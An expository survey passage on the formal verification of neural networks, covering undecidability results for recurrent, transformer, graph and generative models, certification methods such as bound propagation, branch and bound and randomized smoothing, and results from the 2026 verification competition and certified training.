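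There is even one fixed network for which no algorithm can decide, for every rational starting point, whether it reaches its target. This network simulates a universal Turing machine, so it can run any program encoded in the starting point.

Allowing a tolerance does not help here, although it made the query for feedforward sigmoid networks decidable. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the worst output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable under the same three conditions on T. Narrowing the network is known to help only when each layer has one unit, in which case verification takes polynomial time. The case of two units is open. Bournez and colleagues expect that forbidding the network to increase distances would remove the NEXP-hard and undecidable cases, because the simulation has to magnify the later digits to read them.

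The first two results also apply to the local radius if the classifier's input is the starting point. Take a machine that never leaves its accepting state. The classifier places a point of the unit square in the two coordinates that hold the tape, sets the machine to its initial state, and applies the network enough times to simulate T steps. Let the margin be the final value of the flag plus the distance from the state coordinate to the range that represents acceptance. The margin is never negative and is zero exactly when the run is valid and the machine accepts. The tie-inclusive ℓ∞ radius at the center of the square is therefore at most 1/2 exactly when the machine accepts some tape within T steps. Deciding whether the radius is at most 1/2 is NP-complete for T in unary and NEXP-complete for T in binary.

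If the classifier could run for unlimited steps, and its label depended on whether the network ever reached the target, no algorithm could always find the label of x0. The radius would then be uncomputable for a more basic reason than in any feedforward case.

### Neural controllers in a loop

A control system consists of a plant, which is the physical system, and a controller, which measures the plant's state at regular intervals and chooses an input for it. If the controller is a feedforward network N and the plant is in state x, the controller computes u = N(x), the plant moves to a new state P(x, u), and the loop repeats. Each call to N takes a fixed number of operations, but the whole system behaves like a recurrent network. The usual safety question is whether any permitted starting state ever leads to a dangerous one.

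Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that this question is undecidable for ReLU controllers, even if the plant only adopts the controller's output as its next state. Their controller simulates a two-counter machine, a program with two counters that hold natural numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The halting problem is undecidable even for programs this simple.

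The system's state consists of three numbers: the current line of the program and the values of the two counters. For each line ℓ, the controller has a small subnetwork that carries out the instruction on that line. A signal such as ReLU(1 − |line − ℓ|) switches the subnetwork on, since it is 1 when the current line is ℓ and 0 at every other whole number. All the subnetworks run in parallel, and the inactive ones copy the three numbers unchanged. In a program with ten instructions, the ten results add up to the new state plus nine copies of the old one, so the last layer subtracts those nine copies.

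This controller has integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the only starting state is (0, 0, 0). A single hidden layer is enough if the network has more inputs and outputs. Each pass through the loop then computes one of the original layers, and a marker that moves through seven extra coordinates indicates when a full step is complete.

Requiring every state to stay within fixed bounds would not avoid the problem. It would rule out the proof by Schilling and Zimmermann, which uses counters that can grow without limit, but not the construction by Bournez and colleagues, which keeps all coordinates between 0 and 1 and gets unlimited memory from the precision of the numbers rather than their size.

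Schilling and Zimmermann also show that the problem is semi-decidable when Büchi automata, the machines that decide linear real arithmetic, can describe the plant. These include plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, as in some models of adaptive cruise control. For each number of steps k, an algorithm can build an automaton and check whether a dangerous state is reachable in exactly k steps. It can therefore decide whether the system is safe over any fixed number of steps. It will also eventually find any failure, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that a system stays safe forever.

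### Classifiers that read sequences

A recurrent network can also classify text. It reads one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers (its hidden state), and gives a label after the last symbol. The computation always halts, but the text can have any length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a classifier, with ReLU units in its hidden state, accepts at least one text. Unlike Dantsin and Wolpert's version of Rice's theorem, this result concerns an ordinary recurrent network, with no jump instructions or unlimited registers.

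The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given two codes that each translate every letter of an alphabet into a string of bits, the problem is to decide whether some nonempty word has the same translation in both. It remains undecidable if every letter's translation begins with 1.

The classifier reads the word and tracks one number for each code. Whenever a translation gains a bit u, its number p becomes (u + p)/2. For example, the bits 1, 1, 0 take p from 0 to 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. The digits after the point are the translation in reverse. Since every translation begins with 1, its reverse ends with 1, so two different translations never give the same number. The classifier accepts if its two numbers are equal at the end.

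Bollig describes these numbers as probabilities in an automaton that moves at random, and shows that the problem is also undecidable if acceptance means strictly exceeding a threshold, so exact ties are not the only source of the difficulty. The undecidability depends on numbers that can hold ever more digits. If the hidden units can only output 0 or 1, the hidden state has finitely many possible values, and an algorithm can decide whether the classifier accepts at least one input.

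A transformer's encoder, which can be used as a classifier, turns each word into a vector that also encodes the word's position. In each layer, attention heads let every position collect information from the others. A head scores each position, turns the scores into weights and computes a weighted average of the vectors. The weights usually come from softmax, but theoretical work often uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

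In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one input, is undecidable for a class of encoders with hardmax attention and ReLU units. The proof uses an undecidable tiling problem. Given a finite set of tile types and rules for which types may be neighbors, the task is to decide whether tiles can fill a staircase whose rows have one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, with specified types for the first and last tiles. The staircase may have any number of rows.

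One can write a tiling as text by listing the tiles row by row. To check that the text follows the tiling rules, the encoder has to compare each tile with the next one in its row and with the one below it. If rows are numbered from 0, the tile below one in row i is i + 1 positions later in the text. The encoder's first two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares neighbors, and the fourth combines the results.

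To make these comparisons, a head must be able to focus on a position p that the network has just calculated. Each position j comes with the numbers j and 1 + 2 + … + j, so a head can give it the score

j·(p + 1/2) − (1 + 2 + … + j) = jp − j²/2,

which is highest when j = p. For p = 4, positions 3, 4 and 5 get the scores 7.5, 8 and 7.5.

The problem remains undecidable with "log-precision", where the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The numbers in the construction grow at most polynomially with that length, so this many bits can store them exactly. It is not known whether the problem is also undecidable for encoders with softmax attention.

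Sälzer and colleagues identify two restrictions that make satisfiability decidable. One is a limit on the length of the text, which makes the problem NP-complete if the input gives the limit in unary and NEXP-complete if it is in binary.

The other restriction is fixed-width arithmetic, in which the number of bits does not depend on the length of the text. An encoder with this restriction cannot distinguish arbitrarily many positions, so its position information must eventually repeat or stay constant. Sälzer and colleagues show that if the position information repeats regularly, any accepted text above a certain exponential length contains a part that can be removed without changing the output. Searching the texts up to that length is therefore enough, which places the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position information, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

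### The radius of a sentence

These undecidability results are about whether any text gets a certain label, whereas a robustness query is only about texts close to a given one. A natural measure of closeness is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

With a finite vocabulary, only finitely many texts lie within edit distance k of a given sentence, so an algorithm can answer the robustness query by running the classifier on each of them. This works for every classifier that always halts, including the encoders whose satisfiability problem is undecidable. It does not work for the halting-time classifier, whose inputs are fractions, because every ball around 0 contains infinitely many fractions.

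Enumeration requires an exact label for each text. An encoder with hardmax attention, ReLU units and rational numbers provides one, and so does any encoder in finite-width arithmetic. With softmax attention over the real numbers, two scores may be too close for any approximation to show which is larger, as in a sigmoid network.

The number of texts grows quickly with edit distance. For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 million texts at distance 1 and 2 trillion at distance 2. In the worst case there is probably no fast alternative to checking them all. If edits can only replace words, the ball of radius n around a sentence of n words contains every text of that length, and the tiling construction shows that deciding whether all these texts get the same label is coNP-complete.

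To find the radius itself, an algorithm can check distance 1, then distance 2, and so on. The search finds the exact radius if some text gets a different label, and otherwise runs forever. Once it has checked every text up to distance k without finding one, the radius must be at least k + 1, so the search gives lower bounds for every classifier that always halts.

The results on satisfiability imply that no algorithm can decide whether an encoder's radius at a given sentence is infinite, meaning that the label never changes at any distance from it. Suppose such an algorithm existed. To find out whether an encoder accepts some text, we could first run the encoder on one sentence. If it rejects that sentence, it accepts some other text exactly when the radius there is finite, so the algorithm would decide satisfiability, which is impossible. Bollig's theorem gives the same conclusion for recurrent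 classifiers. For both kinds of network, we can still decide, for any given k, whether the radius is greater than k.

This limitation has little effect on certification, since a user worried about typing errors or synonyms needs an answer only for small distances. It also disappears if the encoder has a maximum input length, because there are then only finitely many texts. With fixed-width arithmetic, it disappears even without a maximum length. If the encoder accepts at least one text, it accepts one of at most some computable length m, and that text is at most max(n, m) edits away from a sentence of n words. The same argument applies to rejection if we swap the encoder's outputs, so the search can stop at a computable distance.

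Another kind of query keeps the number of words fixed and varies the vectors that represent them within a ball in one of the usual norms. There are then infinitely many inputs, but the computation has a fixed length, so the results for feedforward networks apply. Attention multiplies vectors that both depend on the input, so the query cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic. With hardmax attention and ReLU units, Tarski's algorithm for polynomial inequalities can decide the query. With softmax attention, the query also involves exponentials, and it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

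### Graph networks

A graph network classifies a graph, such as a molecule, or a single node of a graph, such as an account in a social network. Each node starts with a vector of features. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) defines each layer so that a node's new vector depends on its old vector and the sum of its neighbors' vectors. To classify the whole graph, the network adds up the final vectors of all the nodes.

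*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* proves that reachability is undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs, if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and have sufficiently rich connections and labels. Reachability means that some valid graph produces an output that meets a given condition. For networks that classify single nodes, both reachability and adversarial robustness are decidable if each node's degree (its number of neighbors) is bounded.

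The degree limit matters because information travels only one edge per layer. In a three-layer network, a node's label depends only on nodes at most three edges away. If each node has at most four neighbors, as a carbon atom does in a molecule, there are at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 such nodes, so the edges around the node can be arranged in only finitely many ways. For each arrangement, the graph network computes the same function as some feedforward network, which one can verify separately.

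Finite-width arithmetic also limits the numbers a network can use. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) consider queries with linear conditions on a node's features and on the output. For example, they ask whether a network that detects automated accounts in a social network gives a score of at least 0.6 to every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute.

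Their algorithm tries to build a counterexample, starting from the node in question. It guesses the intermediate results and adds neighbors only when a condition requires them. The complete counterexample may contain exponentially many nodes, but the algorithm can explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE for all common activation functions, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is also PSPACE-hard. Verifying quantized feedforward networks, by comparison, reaches this complexity only when specifications address individual bits of very long numbers.

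Local robustness is easier than these questions about all graphs. Suppose an attacker can add or remove at most two edges in a molecule with 30 atoms. There are 435 pairs of atoms, so there are at most 94,830 altered graphs. If the attacker can also change the atoms' features by a small amount, each altered graph gives one robustness query for a feedforward network. This method works even for networks that classify whole graphs. As with sentences, a search through ever larger changes will find the smallest one that changes the label if one exists, but may never halt if none does.

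### Generated text

A model that generates text reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats until it produces a special end token. Bollig notes that the output is undefined if the end token never comes.

Suppose a text generator classifies a prompt by reasoning in writing for as long as necessary and then answering "yes" or "no". The general transformer architecture is Turing-complete, which means that in exact arithmetic it can simulate any Turing machine. A generator could therefore simulate a machine M in its written reasoning and answer "yes" once M halts. An algorithm that predicts every such generator's answer to a single prompt x0 would solve the halting problem. Even the label of x0 is therefore undecidable for these generators, whereas for an encoder only an infinite radius is a problem.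 Rice's theorem applies to the generators directly because they can express every program.

A limit on the number of generated tokens removes this problem. The generator then always halts, so an algorithm can check every prompt within edit distance k by running the generator on it, as long as each choice of token is computable.

Even without a limit on the output, the question is decidable in principle if the model has finite precision and reads only the last C tokens. Assume for now that it always picks the highest-scoring token. The last C tokens then determine everything that follows, so the generator is a finite-state program, and it never finishes if the same C tokens occur twice. To detect a repeat without storing the history, one can run two copies, one twice as fast as the other, and stop when their last C tokens agree. However, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and C = 1,000, there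 are about 10^4699 possible sequences of C tokens, so finding a repeat could take far too long.

The same context limit makes the whole edit-distance radius computable. Only the last C tokens of a prompt affect the answer, so if any prompt gives a different answer, some prompt of at most C tokens does too. The search therefore needs to check only finitely many distances.

Many generators choose tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. One can then define the label as the most probable answer. With finite precision and a fixed C, the generator moves at random among finitely many states, and one can find the probability of each answer by solving a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The label and its radius are therefore still computable, although the system has one equation for each possible sequence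 of C tokens.

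## Certifying a lower bound without computing the radius

For networks of useful size, computing the exact radius usually takes too long even where an algorithm exists, so people bound it from above and below instead. The distance from x0 to any input with a different label is an upper bound, and any distance within which the label has been proved not to change is a lower bound. A complete verifier can narrow the gap between the two as far as its running time allows.

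The two-unit classifier from earlier shows how the methods compare. Its margin is

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2),

and its ℓ∞ radius at x0 = (0, 0) is 1/2. We write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the two weighted sums.

### Attacks

An attack searches for an input with a different label, usually by moving in a direction that reduces the margin. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps and moves the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Suppose PGD starts at (0.1, 0) in the ball of radius 0.6. Both units are on, so the margin is 2 − 3x1 + x2, and PGD raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches the corner (0.6, −0.6). The margin there is 2 − 2·1.2 = −0.4, so the radius is at most 0.6. On the segment from this corner back to x0, the margin at (t, −t) is 2 − 4t, so bisecting the segment brings the upper bound as close to 1/2 as we like.

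Running the classifier on the new input confirms the upper bound. A failed attack does not prove a lower bound, because the gradient can be misleading. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain that some defenses flatten the margin at the training points but leave it curving sharply nearby. An attack that relies on the gradient at x0 then fails even if a nearby input has a different label.

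### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. If each input x_i of a unit lies between l_i and u_i, the smallest possible weighted sum uses l_i where the weight is positive and u_i where it is negative, and the largest does the opposite. An activation function that never decreases maps these two sums to the ends of the unit's output range.

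In the ball of radius ε, both z1 and z2 lie between −2ε and 2ε, so both units output between 0 and 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 2 − 2ε − 2·2ε = 2 − 6ε. This is positive for every ε below 1/3, so the radius is at least 1/3. The bound is loose because no single input makes both sums equal 2ε, since z1 = 2ε requires x2 = ε and z2 = 2ε requires x2 = −ε.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose the graph of the ReLU:

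αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper line is z/2 + ε. Using it for both units gives

g(x) ≥ 2 − (z1/2 + ε) − 2(z2/2 + ε) = 2 − 3ε − (3/2)x1 + (1/2)x2.

The right-hand side is smallest at (ε, −ε), where it equals 2 − 5ε, so the radius is at least 2/5. The bound uses the lower line when a unit's output raises the margin. CROWN, a widely used version of this method, sets α by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts α to get the best bound.

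Both methods take polynomial time and work for sigmoid, tanh, sine and any other activation function that we can bound with intervals or lines. They are sound over the real numbers, but rounding can invalidate their proofs for the deployed program. They are incomplete because a bound of zero or less does not show whether the label changes.

### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.45, the linear bound is 2 − 5ε = −0.25, which settles nothing. Branch and bound splits the query into two, one for inputs where a chosen unit is off and one for inputs where it is on. Splitting on the first unit gives:

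- Off: the unit outputs 0, so g(x) ≥ 2 − (z2 + 2ε) ≥ 2 − 4ε = 0.2.
- On: the unit outputs z1, so g(x) ≥ 2 − z1 − (z2 + 2ε) = 2 − 2ε − 2x1 ≥ 2 − 4ε = 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so the classifier is robust at ε = 0.45. The same split proves robustness for every ε below 1/2.

If we split on the second unit first, the bound for the "on" case is still 2 − 5ε, and we need another split. Because the order affects the number of splits, verifiers use heuristics to choose the next unit.

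The subproblems form a tree. The verifier keeps splitting any subproblem whose bound is not positive, and stops when it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. Once it has fixed all N ReLU units, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

In the worst case the tree has 2^N leaves, but it is often much smaller. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 nodes for five networks that classify digits and small photographs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found that the bound almost always improves as the verifier fixes more units along a branch. Their tool therefore fixes several units at once and skips computing the bounds in between, which reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%.

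For sigmoid, GELU and other smooth units, a verifier can split a unit's range or the input region into smaller pieces, where the enclosing lines fit more closely. As before, the verifier can run forever on a query only if the smallest margin in the ball is exactly zero.

Even a complete verifier becomes incomplete under a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows why timeouts should be counted separately. It uses a verifier to find which pixels of an image can change without affecting its label. Earlier definitions counted a pixel as important if the verifier ran out of time on it. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, this marked much of the image as important. Listing timeouts separately left a small group of important pixels, for which the verifier had found an actual change of label.

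### Mixed-integer programming

Branch and bound, as described so far, answers a query about one value of ε. Mixed-integer programming can minimize the distance directly. For a ReLU unit with sum z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0, and y = z and z ≥ 0 when a = 1. For each rival class, we minimize t subject to these constraints, to |x_i − x0_i| ≤ t for every coordinate, and to the rival scoring at least as high as c. The smallest of these minima is the tie-inclusive ℓ∞ radius.

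The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, whose optimal value is a lower bound on the radius. It then branches on a = 0 and a = 1 to improve the bound.

Tighter limits l and u can raise the lower bound substantially. If the inputs in the example can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then l = −2 and u = 2, and the first linear program gives the trivial bound 0. If an attack has already found the tie at (1/2, −1/2), the solver needs to search only inputs between −1/2 and 1/2. The limits then shrink to −1 and 1, the first bound rises to 1/4, and branching raises it to 1/2.

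The solver keeps the nearest counterexample found so far and a lower bound that covers all open branches. Both remain valid if the search stops early. The method is complete for ReLU and other piecewise linear units when the inputs come from a bounded region. For sigmoid units, enclosing the curve between linear pieces still gives a lower bound, but not always the exact radius.

### Lipschitz bounds

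A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin if moving the input a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. A margin of g(x0) > 0 then cannot reach zero within distance g(x0)/L, so

radius ≥ g(x0)/L.

For distances in ℓ∞, the smallest valid L for a ReLU network is the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient. In the example, the gradients on the four linear pieces are (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−2, 2) and (−3, 1), with ℓ1 norms 0, 2, 4 and 4. So L = 4, and the bound at (0, 0) is 2/4 = 1/2, which equals the true radius. At (−1, 0), where both units are off, the margin is also 2, so the bound is also 1/2. But the true radius is 1, because the margin stays at 2 until a unit switches on.

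Finding the best L is hard for large networks because it depends on which activation patterns can occur, but a cruder constant is easy to compute. In the example, each sum changes by at most 2d, so the margin changes by at most 2d + 2·2d = 6d, which gives the bound 1/3.

For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues let the slope of every unit take any value between 0 and 1, even if no input produces that combination of slopes. Finding the largest gradient then resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Semidefinite programming gives a good upper bound on MAXCUT in polynomial time, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapt it to bound L. The result depends only on the weights, so one computation for each pair of classes covers every input. For ten digits, this took about eight hours.

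Lipschitz bounds are sound for any activation function with a known limit on its slope, such as 1/4 for the sigmoid. They are incomplete because they never produce a counterexample and can be well below the true radius.

### Why certificates are possible when the radius is uncomputable

An undecidability theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but not one that sometimes returns "unknown". Sound but incomplete methods therefore exist for every class of programs, although some may almost always return "unknown".

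For networks with a known Lipschitz constant, we can do much better. Recall the ReLU network with margin

g(x) = 1 − x + (1 − s)·ReLU(x − 1) − (1 − s)·ReLU(x − 2),

whose strict radius at 0 is uncomputable because it is 1 or 2 depending on whether a Turing machine M halts. The number s always lies between 0 and 1, so the three terms that depend on x have slopes of size at most 1, and L = 3 is a Lipschitz constant. The margin at 0 is 1, so the radius is at least 1/3 in both cases.

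The same calculation works for sigmoid and GELU networks with rational weights. If the margin at x0 is positive, approximating it closely enough and dividing by L gives a positive certificate without assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

### Randomized smoothing

The errors of layer-by-layer bounds accumulate in deep networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network. It uses a base classifier F to define a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that F is most likely to return for an input x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

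Suppose that, with noise around x0, F returns class A with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB, where pA > pB. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A at every input within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25·(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

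The proof covers the worst possible F. Moving the input a distance d shifts the noisy points by d. The probability of A falls fastest if F returns A exactly on one side of a flat boundary and the shift points straight toward the other side. Even then, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). Similarly, the probability of a rival class rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). A therefore remains the most probable class as long as d is less than R.

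The proof does not depend on the network's activation functions, arithmetic or size. F only has to return a label for each noisy input, and each label must have a well-defined probability under the noise. This is enough because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to F. Suppose F changes its label only in a ball of radius 0.001 centered 0.01 from x0. F's radius at x0 is then 0.009, but the ball barely affects the smoothed classifier, whose radius can be far larger.

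The probabilities pA and pB usually cannot be calculated exactly, so one estimates them by running F on many noisy copies of x0. The certificate then holds only with a stated probability. If F returns A on all 100,000 copies, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Taking pB = 1 − pA gives R ≈ 3.81σ. A million copies would raise this only to about 4.35σ. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise, which makes the images harder to classify. If the two leading classes are too close in probability, the procedure gives no certificate.

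The guarantee is also much weaker in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around an image with 150,528 pixel values contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one gray level.

Smoothing works on very large models because it only has to run them. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter noise-removing model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. They certified correct labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for 71% of the test images they used from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

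### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition tests methods that analyze the network itself. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. These results are for six of the tools:

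| Tool | Queries solved | Wrong verdicts or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It left 208 queries without a verdict. SuperSimple solved 46% of the queries just by running an attack and then computing linear bounds without splitting. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

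The tool Agate made 955 errors, many of them caused by a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made one error, in a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary attacks rarely find them. In another benchmark, the queries encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 queries correctly.

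A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, including some that allowed only one pixel to change and others that allowed all 150,528 input values to change. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties.

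The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. No other tool found a counterexample, so the competition counted them all as correct. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images on which an attack succeeded, and Ladner and colleagues report the designers' warning that the remaining queries may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks. The competition does not establish whether its result on the transformer queries reflects a real advance or a bug.

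Designers often choose hard queries and remove easy ones, so these success rates do not estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can certify.

### Differences between training runs

A certificate applies to one trained network, and training the same design again can give a very different result. Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers differed only in their random seed. At ε = 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of test inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. For ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was as high as 11.8 points.

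Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the 11 reports a confidence interval. This is a good reason to train several networks before claiming an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show that the published improvements are due to chance, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for robustness may vary less.

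The large percentages also correspond to small differences in radius. The average certified share of the digit classifiers falls by about 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so a network whose certifiable radii were all 0.001 larger than another's would have a certified share about 30 points higher at ε = 0.007.

Picking the best seed isn't reliable either. Le and Cao split the test inputs into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation was at least 0.966 for digits but as low as 0.311 for the Mars images, where a network that did well on one half often did not do well on the other.

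### Training networks to be verifiable

Raghunathan and colleagues respond directly to Rice's theorem. They accept that verifying arbitrary networks is hard, but argue that "it is possible to *learn* neural networks that are amenable to verification", just as programmers can write programs that they can verify. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions knows that the program will halt. Similarly, a developer can choose the network's design and train it so that a particular certificate works well.

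They tested this by adding their bound on the gradient to the training objective of a digit classifier with 500 hidden units. The classifier mislabeled 4.2% of unmodified test images. At ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, PGD raised the error to about 15%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%.

The semidefinite certificate was much less useful for networks trained in other ways. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their network with one that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained for a different certificate, based on linear programming. The semidefinite certificate gave an upper bound of 93% on the error of Kolter and Wong's network, although the PGD attack produced an error of just 22%. The linear-programming certificate gave a bound of 26% for that network, but 99% for the network of Raghunathan and colleagues.

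Ease of verification therefore depends on how a network computes its function, so unlike robustness, it is not an extensional property. ReluSplitter, a tool that produced one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network to make the proof harder without changing the function. For example, a unit whose sum z is always positive outputs z. The expression τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) also equals z, but if z can be above or below τ, a verifier now has two units that may be on or off.

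Current training methods substantially reduce accuracy. Many build on interval bounds. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimizes a weighted average of the loss under an attack and the worst loss that interval bounds allow. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

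| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

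Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training at ε = 8/255, a change most people would barely notice, lowers this to about 57%, and only about 35% of the images get a certificate.

Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all its unresolved images were robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, while the standard network's is at most 72.62%. We therefore can't tell which is more robust.

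Better tuning has brought small gains. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) improved both accuracy and certified accuracy by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and by about two on TinyImageNet. It also found that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance because researchers had tuned their methods on the test images. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, verification still took 208 hours in total, down from 1,311.

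The evidence supports Raghunathan and colleagues' main point that training can make a network much easier to verify. It does not support their hope of ending the problem of adversarial images, at least with current methods.

The rest of the system also has to be verifiable. The satellite fault detector that Longuet and colleagues studied uses two networks with ten hidden units each, small enough for the verifier Marabou to settle every query. But the networks receive their inputs from a Python program that processes the sensor measurements. No available tool could analyze that program, so Longuet and colleagues ran it on ten perturbed copies of each measurement series and verified the networks on the range of observed outputs. Other perturbations can produce outputs outside that range, so the proofs cover the two networks but not the detector as a whole.
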